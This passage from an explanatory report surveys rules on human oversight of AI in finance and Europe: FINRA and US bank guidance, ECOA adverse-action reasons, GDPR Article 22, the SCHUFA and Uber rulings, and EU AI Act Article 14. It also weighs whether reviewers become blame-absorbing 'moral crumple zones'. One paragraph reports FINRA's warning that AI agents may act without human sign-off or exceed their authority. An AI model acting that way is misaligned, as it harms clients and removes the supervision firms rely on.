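In finance, most regulators have applied existing duties to AI instead of writing a new rule that a person must approve each output. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, requires each firm to supervise its business whatever technology it uses, so a firm is still responsible if its chatbot gives a client unsuitable advice. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve material meant for more than 25 retail investors before the firm uses it, but firms can check only a sample of messages to individual clients.

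FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was the first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or be hard to audit. It urged firms to test for accuracy and keep records of prompts and outputs, as InvestmentNews reports in *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that FINRA stressed human involvement throughout. These are recommendations, but the duty to supervise that underlies them is enforceable, so a firm that ignored them could struggle to defend itself if an agent harmed a client.

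The main US guidance for banks on quantitative models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with two other agencies to replace guidance from 2011. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices.

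Even so, the guidance contains a useful standard for review, which the agencies call "effective challenge". The people who question a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior accountant who approves an agent's entries may lack all three. A senior banker has the standing but may lack independence if their bonus depends on the deal.

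The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in late 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks use stronger controls and more direct human oversight where a failure would do more harm and where the system has more authority, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help write the document, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.

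Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, writes that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners already ask about AI in every routine examination, but the agencies had not prescribed specific practices by the summer. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a common set of questions and risk tiers. A bank may therefore have to explain its human checks to an examiner even where no rule specifies which outputs a person must see.

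In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice and research from language models as high-risk, and told firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. This check would catch an invented revenue figure, but would be less likely to catch a company missing from a market screen or advice that ignored when a client needed the money, because every statement in such an answer can be true.

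US lenders have a different duty, which applies whether a person or a program decides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them of their right to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used, which rules out asking a language model to write a plausible explanation afterwards. A lender could test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the application again, as with a model's explanation of a diagnosis.

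This duty gives applicants something they can check. An applicant may know that a debt on the file belongs to someone else, which no reviewer at the bank could know. However, the duty does not prevent errors the way a person's approval might.

### When a person's involvement counts in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that it could apply even where a human could have made the decision.

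According to European data protection authorities, a company's decisions are still "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" each time. Their guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Courts have also considered how decisions are made in practice, not just the formal procedure. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but follows the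 score nearly every time.

Uber argued that its staff had been involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof matters because a company can produce records of its own reviews far more easily than a driver or loan applicant can.

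The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by requiring certain high-risk systems to be designed for oversight. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. Under Article 14, the design must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
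- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

A related article requires the hospital or bank using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is closer to a real safeguard than a signature. But awareness of automation bias is a low standard, since even the trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when given flawed recommendations.

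None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The EU gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened companies' general duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

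Much of the work described in earlier sections falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. An agent that closes a company's books or builds a buyout model does not normally fit any of the listed categories, so the company must decide for itself who checks the result.

### Does human oversight shift the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

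Suppose a physician needs ten minutes to check a proposed denial properly, so they can check 48 in an eight-hour day, but the insurer sends 480. The physician can spend one minute on each or leave most unchecked. If they sign all 480 and a patient comes to harm, the physician appears responsible because they signed, although the insurer set the workload. The same problem arises when a reviewer has enough time but cannot see the source documents.

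*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. The policies concern governments, but the argument also applies to the FDA's exemption, which relies on clinicians being able to catch errors but does not test whether they do.

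Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that it gives professionals a reason to resist. Unlike a program, a physician who could lose their licence has grounds to refuse an impossible workload. But this works only if the employer cannot easily replace the physician with someone more compliant. Removing the reviewer also does not guarantee that anyone else will accept the blame, although the eye-screening manufacturer did.

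The duty to review can fall on a company or its managers rather than on the individual reviewer. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs are suing the company, not the physicians who signed the denials. The AI Act will make employers responsible for giving overseers enough support. In Britain, each major area of a bank has a named senior manager, whom regulators can punish for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Unlike a junior reviewer, that manager can hire more reviewers or switch off a failing system.

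The critics are right about rules that require only a signature, but much less so about rules that also require reviewers to have time, information and authority. Green proposes requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital or insurer could do this by planting known errors among real cases and measuring, at the normal workload, how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they overturn correct outputs. None of the rules described above sets a threshold for either rate, so a company can comply with many of them without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.
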